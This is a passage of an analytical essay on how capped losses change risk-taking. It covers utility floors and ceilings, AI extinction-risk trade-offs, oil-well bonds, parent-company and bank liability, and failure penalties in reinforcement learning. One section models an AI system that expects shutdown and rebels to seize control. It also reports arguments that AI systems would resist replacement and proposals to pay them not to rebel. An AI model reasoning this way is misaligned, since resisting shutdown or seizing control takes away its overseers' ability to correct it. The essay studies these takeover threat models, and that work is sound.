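Millner shows that total welfare can fall without limit even if every individual's utility is bounded, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people may dominate the total. A government could therefore have reason to treat a catastrophe as far worse than any of its citizens would when deciding for themselves.

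### Floors and ceilings

Losses below a utility floor don't matter to an agent, and neither do gains above a ceiling. Theorists call a utility function with either limit "bounded," which is easy to misread because a floor makes an agent more willing to risk a catastrophe for a large prize, while a ceiling makes it less willing.

| Utility function | Levels of wealth | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
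| √w | zero and above | 0 | none |
| log w | above zero | none | none |
| −1/w | above zero | none | 0 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | all | none | 1 |
| √max(w, 0) | all | 0 | none |

Only the last function makes an agent risk-seeking, and it does so where wealth can fall below zero. A ceiling on utility does not have this effect, since the fourth function has one and is risk-averse at every level of wealth. The original St. Petersburg game is a reason to give utility a ceiling, and the version with losses is a reason to give it a floor.

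### Death as a personal floor

Death limits what a person can lose even if they are rich and fully liable. For someone who cares only about their own life, dying in an accident and dying along with everyone else are equally bad.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth from AI. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Death has a utility of zero, and a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6. With logarithmic utility, each further year of AI adds 0.1 to the utility of a year of life, while the risk reduces expected utility by 1% of its current level. Using AI remains worthwhile until the utility of a year of life reaches 10, which takes 40 years. By then, the chance that everyone has died is about one in three.

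Jones finds that people should be much more cautious if the value of extra consumption falls faster. A risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more has this effect and puts a ceiling on utility. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. They should then use the AI for only about four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%. Even if AI offered unlimited consumption at once, utility would rise only from 6 to 7, so people should refuse any chance of extinction above one in seven. Death causes the same loss of utility in both versions of the model, so the extra caution comes from the ceiling.

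Longer lives are a different kind of benefit because the ceiling applies to the value of each year, not to the number of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI that is far more capable than humans and could cure aging. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it. Take a person with 40 years left who would live another 1,400 if the technology worked. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, the figure in Bostrom's simplest model.

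That figure compares launching with never launching, so it does not show that people should launch now. If the risk today is 20% and the person has a 1% chance of dying within the year, waiting a year is better for them if it reduces the risk below about 19.2%. The larger the prize, the more they lose by failing to survive the launch. Bostrom's more detailed models include safety progress of this kind, and he sums up the strategy they often favor as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing before full use.

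In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He says in the forum version that he set aside the perspective of reducing existential risk for its own sake, and that an overall judgment would need to include it. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent under present circumstances. A commenter on the paper predicts that people will quote the calculation as a general case for acceleration, despite its narrow assumptions. The response in the same discussion is that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complicated ethics, so their implications are worth working out.

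The surgery comparison is also misleading because a patient consents to an operation that can kill only the patient, while a developer that launches a dangerous system also gambles with the lives of people who would refuse, and with any future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity. No liability rule can correct this incentive, because a court cannot penalize a developer who has died in the disaster.

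### AI systems with nothing to lose

An AI system that expects its developer to shut it down may have nothing to lose by rebelling. Suppose a system values taking control of the world at 100 and being shut down at 0, and believes that an attempt has a 10% chance of success. If it expects to be shut down whatever it does, behaving well has an expected value of 0 and rebelling has an expected value of 10. Threatening to shut it down after a failed attempt does not change this comparison. Designers can increase the penalty for failure while a system is in training, but a penalty cannot make a system worse off if it is about to be shut down anyway.

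Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts capable AI systems in this position. A company that owns a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own has every reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side does best by trying to disable the other permanently, although both would be better off at peace. New legal penalties would do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be turned off.

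Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would work, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because any benefit to the system would be a loss to its owner. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system could then, for example, trade a new cancer treatment for computing power. Each trade would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give the system something to lose by rebelling. In the example above, a system that expected future trade worth 15 would no longer rebel for an average gain of 10. An AI system that owns nothing is also completely judgment-proof, so letting it own property would give its victims something to collect.

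This remedy depends on people having something to offer for a long time. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI systems became better at every task, for the same reason that countries trade with less productive neighbors. They do not claim that trade would prevent every conflict. If the system's chance of success rose from 10% to 20%, trade worth 15 would no longer be enough.

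The threat of termination can also make an agent too cautious. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) models agents that must stop when their resources run out, and finds that this limit can make them either risk-seeking or risk-averse, much as future profits can make a firm's owners either gamble or act cautiously. Either way, the agent may make choices its user would not want, because the user does not face the same cutoff.

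### Paying an AI system not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a way for developers to secure an AI's cooperation with a smaller offer. It considers an AI that secretly wants something its developers do not, such as making paperclips, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI maximizes its expected resources, a developer would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal, which nobody could credibly promise.

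The proposal is to train AI systems so that additional resources quickly lose their value to them. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, owning the universe is worth at most 1, so a 50% chance of it is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

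which requires about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day at a 10% discount rate. If it is 90% sure of being paid, about $81 is enough. In this scheme, a failed rebellion still leaves the system with nothing. The developer does not lower the floor but puts a ceiling on what the system can gain by gambling.

A system so risk-averse that it valued almost nothing beyond its first few dollars would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394. Forethought therefore recommends a moderate level of risk aversion and shows that there is a lot of room for error. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would cost about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for a highly capable worker.

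The scheme stops working once the system considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment. If it put its chance of success at 52% and its chance of payment at 51%, no sum would be large enough, because the value it places on money has a ceiling too. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may be this confident, and hopes to make deals with earlier ones that could help with safety research. Training is also difficult because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out, developers can train only on small gambles, but the caution would have to carry over to astronomically large ones. The square-root agent, which is cautious with small stakes but reckless with huge ones, shows that this may not happen.

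Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems have goals stable enough to bargain over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that they are divided on how coherent those goals are, if they exist at all. Readers of Forethought's newsletter worried that if payment prevents the attempts that would have failed, the first rebellion anyone sees may be one that succeeds. Forethought answers that people could pay a system to reveal that its goals are wrong, which would give them the same warning without the damage. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replies that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence a system produced in a laboratory as part of a deal.

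## What firms, banks and people did when their losses were capped

In 2002, Texas began requiring all its oil and gas producers to post a bond, which changed how much they stood to lose from the damage they did. Until then, many small producers could run out of money, abandon an unsealed well and leave the state to deal with it. With the usual kind of bond, the producer pays a premium to an outside company, which promises to pay the state if the producer does not meet its obligations.

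### Texas producers and the bond requirement

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to test whether small producers had been taking risks they could not pay for. A fifth of Texas producers took in less than $27,000 a year (online appendix). Boomhower estimates that an orphan well, an unsealed well whose operator has gone out of business, causes about $120,000 in expected damage. Nearly all of that comes from the risk of contaminated groundwater, and he warns that the figure depends on many strong assumptions. If it is roughly right, one orphan well could cost other people more than any of these producers took in over four years.

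Oil and gas producers in Texas could not choose when the bond requirement began to apply to them. The Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry there, assigns each firm a month for renewing its annual license, and the requirement applied from the firm's first renewal after February 2002. For a year, some firms therefore had to hold bonds while otherwise similar firms did not yet need them.

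Many small firms left the industry instead. The table gives the percentage of firms already producing before 1997 that left in each year (March to February).

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

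The largest firms left at almost the same rate as the year before, as the theory predicts, because they could already pay for the damage. Exit rates then stayed low for years. Some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway, although rising oil prices must also have kept firms in business.

The smallest four-fifths of firms cut their output by about 5% when the requirement reached them. Boomhower found no measurable change in output around license renewals in the three years before or the three years after. Small firms also gave up some of their best sites. Almost 13% of the high-quality leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed hands in 2002, compared with about 4% in a normal year. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest had come from high-cost wells that may have done more harm than good.

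Environmental outcomes improved sharply. Departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month before the change and about 3 a month afterwards. When firms are weighted by the number of leases they operated, orphan wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter across the state and by a third among the smaller firms. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

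Part of this improvement came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a short account of the study, notes that the producers with the worst environmental records left the market. Whether a bad operator reforms or quits matters little for public policy, but it matters for the theory, because quitting reduces the level of activity while reforming increases the level of care.

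The comparison with Louisiana, where producers faced no such new rule, makes it less likely that a national trend explains these results. Relative to Louisiana, exits rose by 7.5 percentage points, slightly more than in the Texas figures alone, and blowouts fell by 51% rather than the 69% in the Texas figures alone. The blowout result is still the least certain. Half the records lack the permit number that would link a blowout to a firm, so Boomhower could measure the fall only for the whole state and could not show that small firms caused it.

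The timing is also a slight problem, because he dates the fall in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before the first firms had to comply. But producers had a reason to improve their safety records early, because insurers look at those records when they set premiums.

A more basic difficulty is that the bond raised what a careless producer could lose but also added a yearly cost for careful producers. A plain license fee would have driven out some small firms too, but it would have given nobody a reason to seal a well before leaving. The exits are therefore weaker evidence about the floor than the fall in orphan wells.

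None of this solved the problem permanently. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, plus about 159,000 inactive wells that could be orphaned if their operators fail. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026) puts the cost of dealing with the state's orphan wells at a record $202 million. These totals are consistent with Boomhower, who measured how often departing firms abandoned wells in the years around the change. But a bond raises the most a firm can lose only by the amount of the bond, and deeper wells and higher prices have made the clean-up more expensive.

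### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision moved the limit on losses in the opposite direction. American law makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. The operator is often a subsidiary, a company that another company owns, and the question is whether the parent must pay when the subsidiary cannot. A clean-up under this law costs $43 million on average, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has claimed billions from single companies that then went bankrupt and paid only a fraction.

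Before 1998, whether a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere did so only when the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself or had abused the corporate form.

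Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in the regions where they already had it (*The Limits of Limited Liability*). About half of the plants were in each group. The data cover almost 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Many parents owned plants in both kinds of region, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same owner. They could also compare plants that used the same chemical. These comparisons rule out many other explanations, such as a parent in financial trouble or a chemical going out of use.

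Plants whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They did not produce more or employ more people, but they made 15% to 17% fewer of the equipment and process changes that reduce waste. That percentage fall is large, but the changes were rare, with plants reporting one for only about one chemical in twenty each year. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline.

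The extra pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, which fits the theory, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have understood that this protection was valuable. Around the date of the oral arguments, shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling rose about 1% more than expected.

Financial pressure may also explain some of the increase in pollution. The effect was concentrated among parent companies that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress, and Akey and Appel suggest that such firms may have skimped on pollution control to save cash for more urgent needs. But tight budgets alone would not explain why the change began with the ruling and only in some regions. Managers' incentives also played a part, since pollution rose more where executives' pay rewarded volatility in the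 share price.

Plants report their own emissions, though an EPA audit found the reports accurate to within 3% in most industries. About 85% of the observations show no release into the ground, so a minority of plants accounts for the result. Akey and Appel note that after the ruling the EPA may have become reluctant to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries, because it could no longer expect money from their parents. This possibility is harder to dismiss than misreporting. Before the ruling, plants whose parents were exposed to liability were also doing more to cut waste than the other plants. Akey and Appel read this as a sign that liability was working, but a plant that has just replaced its equipment has less left to replace, so some of the later decline in this work might have happened anyway.

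An increase of 5% to 9% is small compared with the changes in Texas, but the ruling also had a smaller effect on how much firms could lose. Subsidiaries could still lose their own assets, and a separate law continued to regulate waste at working plants. The Texas rule applied to firms that had almost nothing to lose, and it brought in an outside company with its own money at risk.

### Handing the danger to a smaller firm

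Firms can also limit their losses by having another company do the dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked at work that exposes people to substances that make them ill many years later. The damages can be enormous, but the delay gives a company time to stop doing the hazardous stage of production itself and buy the service from a small separate company, which may have few assets or may have closed before anyone sues.

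American courts and legislatures changed the liability rules in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins examined whether small corporations then entered risky industries faster, and concluded that many did. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980.

That is a very large effect to infer from counts of companies. The number of small firms can grow for many reasons, including new technology and taxes, and a count does not show whether a new firm took over a hazardous task from an older one or did the work less safely. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study that used differences between state liability laws, gives only partial support. It found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but that the number of small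 firms had not necessarily grown.

The same study found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. This result appears only when the study adjusts for the possibility that pollution influences which laws a state adopts. The adjustment is reasonable, because if states with more spills are more likely to impose strict liability, a simple comparison will make strict liability look useless or harmful.

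The transfer itself is easier to observe with oil and gas wells, because regulators record each change of operator. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Wells with low revenue changed operators most often, and they tended to go to firms with low revenue. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a well near the end of its life can be worth less than nothing to an owner who expects to pay for sealing it.

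Idle wells that had been transferred were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that passed from a large firm to a small one were about 9 points less likely to be sealed than wells that large firms kept.

Some of these sales may have an innocent explanation, since a small firm with low overheads might be able to keep a well profitable after a large firm would have given up. Wells that went to small firms were more likely to remain in production, but they produced less. Transferred wells as a whole produced about as much as wells that were not transferred. Sellers may also have picked the wells that would be hardest to seal, in which case the buyer's size would matter less than it seems.

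These studies found that in ordinary years the worst wells move from larger firms to small ones. This complicates the lesson from Texas in 2002, when good leases moved the other way. A rule that makes a rich company pay more for accidents also gives it more reason to sell its hazardous assets to a poor one, unless the rule applies to the buyer too.

### Bankers with more and less to lose

Unlike the pollution studies, banking history offers variation in the personal liability of the people in charge. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when managers could be personally liable for their banks' losses. New marital property laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law took effect. Two managers in the same business could therefore have different amounts to lose,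 depending on when they married.

Banks run by managers who had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their own capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. When a long depression began in 1873, they also lost more capital and deposits. The differences were greatest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Age alone would not produce that pattern, though managers who married later were probably younger on average, and youth might explain some of their risk-taking. Of all the field studies, this one comes closest to changing only the limit on one person's losses.

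Research on shareholders has had more mixed results. Under double liability, the rule at most American banks until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed bank could owe an additional sum of up to the face value of their shares. Some states gave shareholders of state-chartered banks ordinary limited liability, also called single liability.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks with single liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, then a common way of dealing with a failing bank. National banks had double liability in every state, so Aldunate and colleagues used them to check that the single-liability states had not simply suffered a worse depression.

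Double liability is unusually good for testing the theory because the money it raises arrives only after a bank has failed, so it cannot prevent the failure directly. Any difference in failure rates has to come from how people behaved beforehand, though those people include depositors as well as owners. Capital requirements are harder to interpret, because a bank that has to hold more capital may survive a crisis because its owners are more careful or just because it has a bigger cushion.

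Anderson, Barth and Choi, in *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*, focus on depositors. They compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they did not. In the boom years from 1925 to 1929, they found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held, though the banks with double liability held, if anything, less.

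Their explanation is that double liability protects depositors, who then have less reason to watch the bank. Bankers with more to lose want to take less risk, but weaker monitoring lets them take more, and the two effects may cancel out. Depositors' behavior fits this account. Banks with single liability had to pay higher interest than banks with double liability, and during the Depression they lost an additional 2.75% of their deposits every six months.

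Like Anderson and colleagues, Aldunate and colleagues found that in 1928 the single-liability banks held no less cash and had borrowed no more than the others. They disagree about why depositors later withdrew more from the single-liability banks. Anderson and colleagues think depositors watched these banks more closely because they had less protection. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors left because the banks were in worse shape, perhaps because they had made riskier loans that did not show up in the published accounts, or because their owners gambled after the first losses. Aldunate and colleagues cannot tell which, and they accept that nervous depositors may have caused some banks to fail that would otherwise have survived.

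Older studies disagree. According to Aldunate and colleagues, Esty found in 1998 that bank assets were more volatile under single liability in a sample of 84 banks, while Calomiris and Wilson found the reverse in about 40 New York City banks. Grossman found that states with single liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises, which is nearly the opposite of the 29% result. Mitchener found no significant relationship at the county level. Most of these studies used small samples or state and county averages. The larger study deserves more weight because it matched individual banks, but it does not settle the question.

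The offsetting effect that Anderson and colleagues describe depends on depositors being able to withdraw their money or ask for more interest. A family that gets its drinking water from near an oil well can do neither, so the pollution studies are the better guide when the people harmed have no dealings with the firm.

### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can assign a cap on losses at random. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, did this with an investment game and found that participants took more risk when they had limited liability. The result matters mainly because the cap changed people's choices even though no bankruptcy court, regulator or lender was involved.

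*Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that more closely resembled the accident models. Participants played firms that could spend money to reduce the chance of an accident that would harm a third party. They spent more on safety under strict liability or a negligence rule than under no liability, and the two rules worked equally well. But it made no difference whether the firm could afford to compensate the victim in full.

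This finding fits poorly with Shavell's model, in which care falls as assets fall, but it does not refute the model, which also implies that a moderate shortfall in assets has little effect. Some participants may also have taken care because they were concerned about the person who would be harmed, and such concern may be stronger toward someone in the same experiment than toward a factory's unknown neighbors.

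The sizes of these effects cannot be converted into field quantities such as pounds of toxic waste. The laboratory evidence on direction is about as mixed as the banking evidence, with a clear response to the cap in one experiment and none in the other. The experiments also limit losses even under "full liability", because researchers normally pay participants and do not let them leave in debt. Full liability in a laboratory therefore usually means losing some of the money that the experimenter has just handed over.

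### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

Boomhower could detect an effect because Texas had more than 10,000 producers, which over about twenty years committed about 11,000 violations of the two rules he studied. A study of catastrophes would have far fewer companies and events. If a new rule halved each company's annual chance of causing a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, a researcher would need to observe about 4,700 company-years with the rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. With five frontier developers in each group, this would take more than 900 years.

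Any conclusion about catastrophes therefore depends on both these studies and a theory of why firms behaved as they did. The theory gives some reason to think that the lesson carries over. In Shavell's model, a driller earning $27,000 a year that risks $120,000 of damage is in the same kind of position as a developer worth $20 billion that risks $500 billion. The large Texas producers could cover the cost of an orphan well, but they could not have done so if one had cost a trillion dollars.

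But a large company usually has more of a reputation and more future profits to protect than a small driller, and more people are watching it. The best evidence that such companies respond to capped losses comes from the Bestfoods ruling, after which pollution rose particularly at plants with publicly traded parents. Those parents, however, were protecting themselves from a subsidiary's debts and were seldom risking the survival of the whole group. No study cited here shows how a large, profitable company behaves when the damage from a single accident could exceed everything it owns.

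The Depression is the closest this research comes to a rare disaster. In 1928, banks whose owners had less to lose looked no different in their cash and borrowing from banks whose owners had more to lose, but they did worse when the economy collapsed. Results from ordinary years may be a poor guide to risks that show only in extreme ones, so a developer's good record on small, frequent failures would be weak evidence about how it treats a large and unlikely one. Even this parallel is loose, because the banks were trying to withstand a disaster that came mostly from outside, whereas a developer would be deciding how likely the disaster was.

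## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents whose penalty for failure is too small

Researchers can observe a simulated robot falling thousands of times, whereas there are too few disasters at AI companies to measure how a liability rule affects them. They can also train the same robot twice, changing only the failure penalty, which is the negative reward for reaching a forbidden state. This removes the rivals, lenders and tight budgets that complicate the studies of firms.

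### How a score gets a floor

Clipping rewards is the most direct way to make a penalty too small. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 helps keep training stable, but it replaces any reward below −1 with −1. If the warehouse robot described earlier lost 5 for dropping a box and 1,000 for wrecking the warehouse, clipping would change both rewards to −1.

Many simulations end an episode, which is one run of a task, as soon as the agent fails, and this has a similar effect. The agent loses the 20 it would have gone on to earn, much as the owners of a bankrupt firm lose their future profits, but it loses nothing for any damage that comes after the failure.

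Discounting makes late losses count for less by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 that arrives 1,000 steps later counts as only 0.04 when the agent acts. Discounting and clipping together put a floor on the total loss. If no single reward is below −1, the discounted total cannot fall below −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Discounting alone does not set a floor, because a designer can always make the late loss larger.

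### Why the sign of ordinary rewards matters

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until the episode ends, which happens when it reaches an exit 30 steps away or a pit 3 steps away. Ignoring discounting, walking to the exit scores −30 and jumping into the pit scores −3, so training favors the pit. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the exit scores 30 and the pit scores 3, but wandering around forever scores even more. Adding a constant changes which behavior scores best only because the agent's choices determine how long the episode lasts.

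*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for idealized agents that no real computer could run. It defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards, and shows that the agent values death the same as a state that gives zero reward forever. If ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. But the agent seeks death if ordinary rewards are all negative, because zero is then the best possible outcome.

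The proof covers only certain death, so it does not show that an agent with positive rewards will be cautious about risk. If a safe action is worth 10, the agent will prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of death and a 40% chance of 30, which is worth 12 on average. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They accept that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

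Some safety methods rely on the sign of the rewards. *RECREG* (2026) gives every unsafe action a value of zero and requires task rewards to be non-negative, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action prefers safe actions. When the safe actions are also worth zero, the method needs an extra rule to break the tie.

### How large the failure penalty must be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a penalty large enough to make safe actions better than unsafe ones. An action is unsafe if it leads either to a failure or to a situation in which failure is unavoidable. Their example of such a situation is a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

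In their setup, actions have predictable results, and failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. After failing, the agent stays where it is and receives −C at every step forever. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The derivation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max on each of the H steps before failure, then −C forever. Its discounted total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).
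2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever and earn at least r_min per step. Its discounted total is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first total is smaller than the second, which requires

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table applies this to rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99. Its last column gives the equivalent penalty for an agent that is penalized once, when it fails, and then receives nothing.

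| Steps until failure (H) | Weight of the first penalty payment (γ^H) | Penalty needed at every step | Penalty needed if paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 23,163 | 2.3 million |

A delayed failure needs a larger penalty because the agent has longer to collect rewards before it fails and because discounting shrinks the penalty in the meantime. But clipping rewards at −1 limits the penalty to 1 per step. A penalty of that size applied at every step is large enough only if failure comes within 68 steps, and a single penalty of −1 is too small even for a failure one step away. If the task's own rewards also go down to −1, the penalty required by the formula is greater than 1 at any delay, so no clipped penalty is large enough.

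These figures are for the worst case, in which the reckless course gives the highest possible reward and the safe one the lowest. If the agent can earn 0.5 per step by staying safe, the penalty needed at every step for a failure 100 steps away drops from 1.73 to 0.37. For a failure 10 steps away, the agent needs no penalty, because losing its future rewards is enough to deter it.

Random outcomes are harder to deal with. An appendix by Thomas and colleagues sketches an extension to these cases, but with rewards from 0 to 1, no penalty can meet its condition. The risky action's chance of early failure, after discounting, would have to exceed the limit on the safe action's chance of ever failing, and the appendix's own definitions rule this out. Also, when two actions have similar chances of failure, such as 10.1% and 9.9%, a larger penalty makes both look worse by almost the same amount.

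### Simulated robots with and without a penalty

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. An episode ended when the hopper, ant or humanoid fell over, or when the cheetah's head touched the ground. The standard versions of some of these tasks give the robot a constant bonus for every step it stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus so that the task reward would not already discourage falling.

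The agent learns a model of how its body moves and uses it to predict up to ten steps ahead, so it can learn about some falls without experiencing them. It recalculates C from the formula as it observes more rewards. With C set to zero, the algorithm is the same as an existing one called MBPO, which learned about as quickly but had more safety violations. Compared with several other safe-learning methods, the agent with the penalty earned similar or higher rewards with a fraction of the violations, averaged over five training runs.

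When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. They could vary the size of the possible loss and observe how behavior changed, which wasn't possible in Texas because there was only one bond requirement to study. However, they counted violations during training, so the totals reflect both how early each agent learned to stay upright and how safe it was in the end.

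### When a large enough penalty exists

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a large enough finite penalty for failure makes an agent safe if its actions have predictable results and there is a limit to how long it can delay a failure that has become unavoidable. With such a penalty, the agent avoids failure wherever it can and otherwise performs its task as well as possible. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

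In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses reward while it stands on a shelf, gains reward while it falls off, and breaks when it lands. It stops losing reward if it reaches the far end of the shelf. Suppose rewards lose about 63% of their value each second, and the robot needs five seconds to reach the far end. If the fall lasts one second, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 to deter the robot from falling off. If the fall lasts five seconds, the penalty must exceed about 295. But if the designer penalizes the robot for leaving the shelf instead of for landing, a penalty of about 1 is enough. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable.

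The necessary penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function. In a simplified satellite simulation, failure meant crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the right height, regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on its way to failure. A reward function that instead penalized high speeds and thruster use required a penalty of 136. With a penalty of 1, the agent rated some positions from which failure was unavoidable above safe ones.

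A penalty cannot easily make an agent accept a small, fixed amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores equally well, so training could settle on any of them. Their proof also does not cover agents that approximate values with neural networks, as most modern agents do.

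*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) later extended and qualified this result for agents that earn extra reward for varying their actions, a common way to encourage exploration. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty eliminates failure, but a large enough one can bring its behaviour as close as the designer likes to that of an agent forbidden to fail. Above a finite threshold, the two agents' most likely actions are the same. The reward for variety can also help the agent cope with noise in its movements. For example, fewer actions are safe beside a cliff, so the agent keeps further from the edge.

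For language models, *The Weakest Link* (2026) shows that increasing the penalty drives violations to zero only if some policy can satisfy the constraint. If none can, the penalty grows without limit for every policy.

### Letting the agent learn its own penalty

Designers rarely know how long an agent can take to fail or how much reward it might earn first. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest penalty that leads to safe behavior whatever the task rewards are. Smaller penalties can leave the agent unsafe, and larger ones can slow its learning.

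Nangue Tasse and colleagues bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter measures how many steps a task can take, and the controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of failure. A sufficient penalty is the range of the rewards times the diameter, divided by the controllability. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a diameter of 100, this penalty is 200 if the choice of policy changes the chance of failure by at least 50 percentage points. If the change can be as small as 0.2 points, as with the 10.1% and 9.9% risks above, the penalty is 50,000. They also prove that estimating the exact penalty is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Their practical algorithm approximates it from the agent's estimates of how much reward it can expect.

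One test used a small grid with a pool of lava between the agent and its goal. When the agent moved reliably, it learned a fairly small penalty and took the short route. When its moves were often random, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer, safer route. It still failed more often than the reliable agent because it started next to the lava and could fall in regardless of which move it chose.

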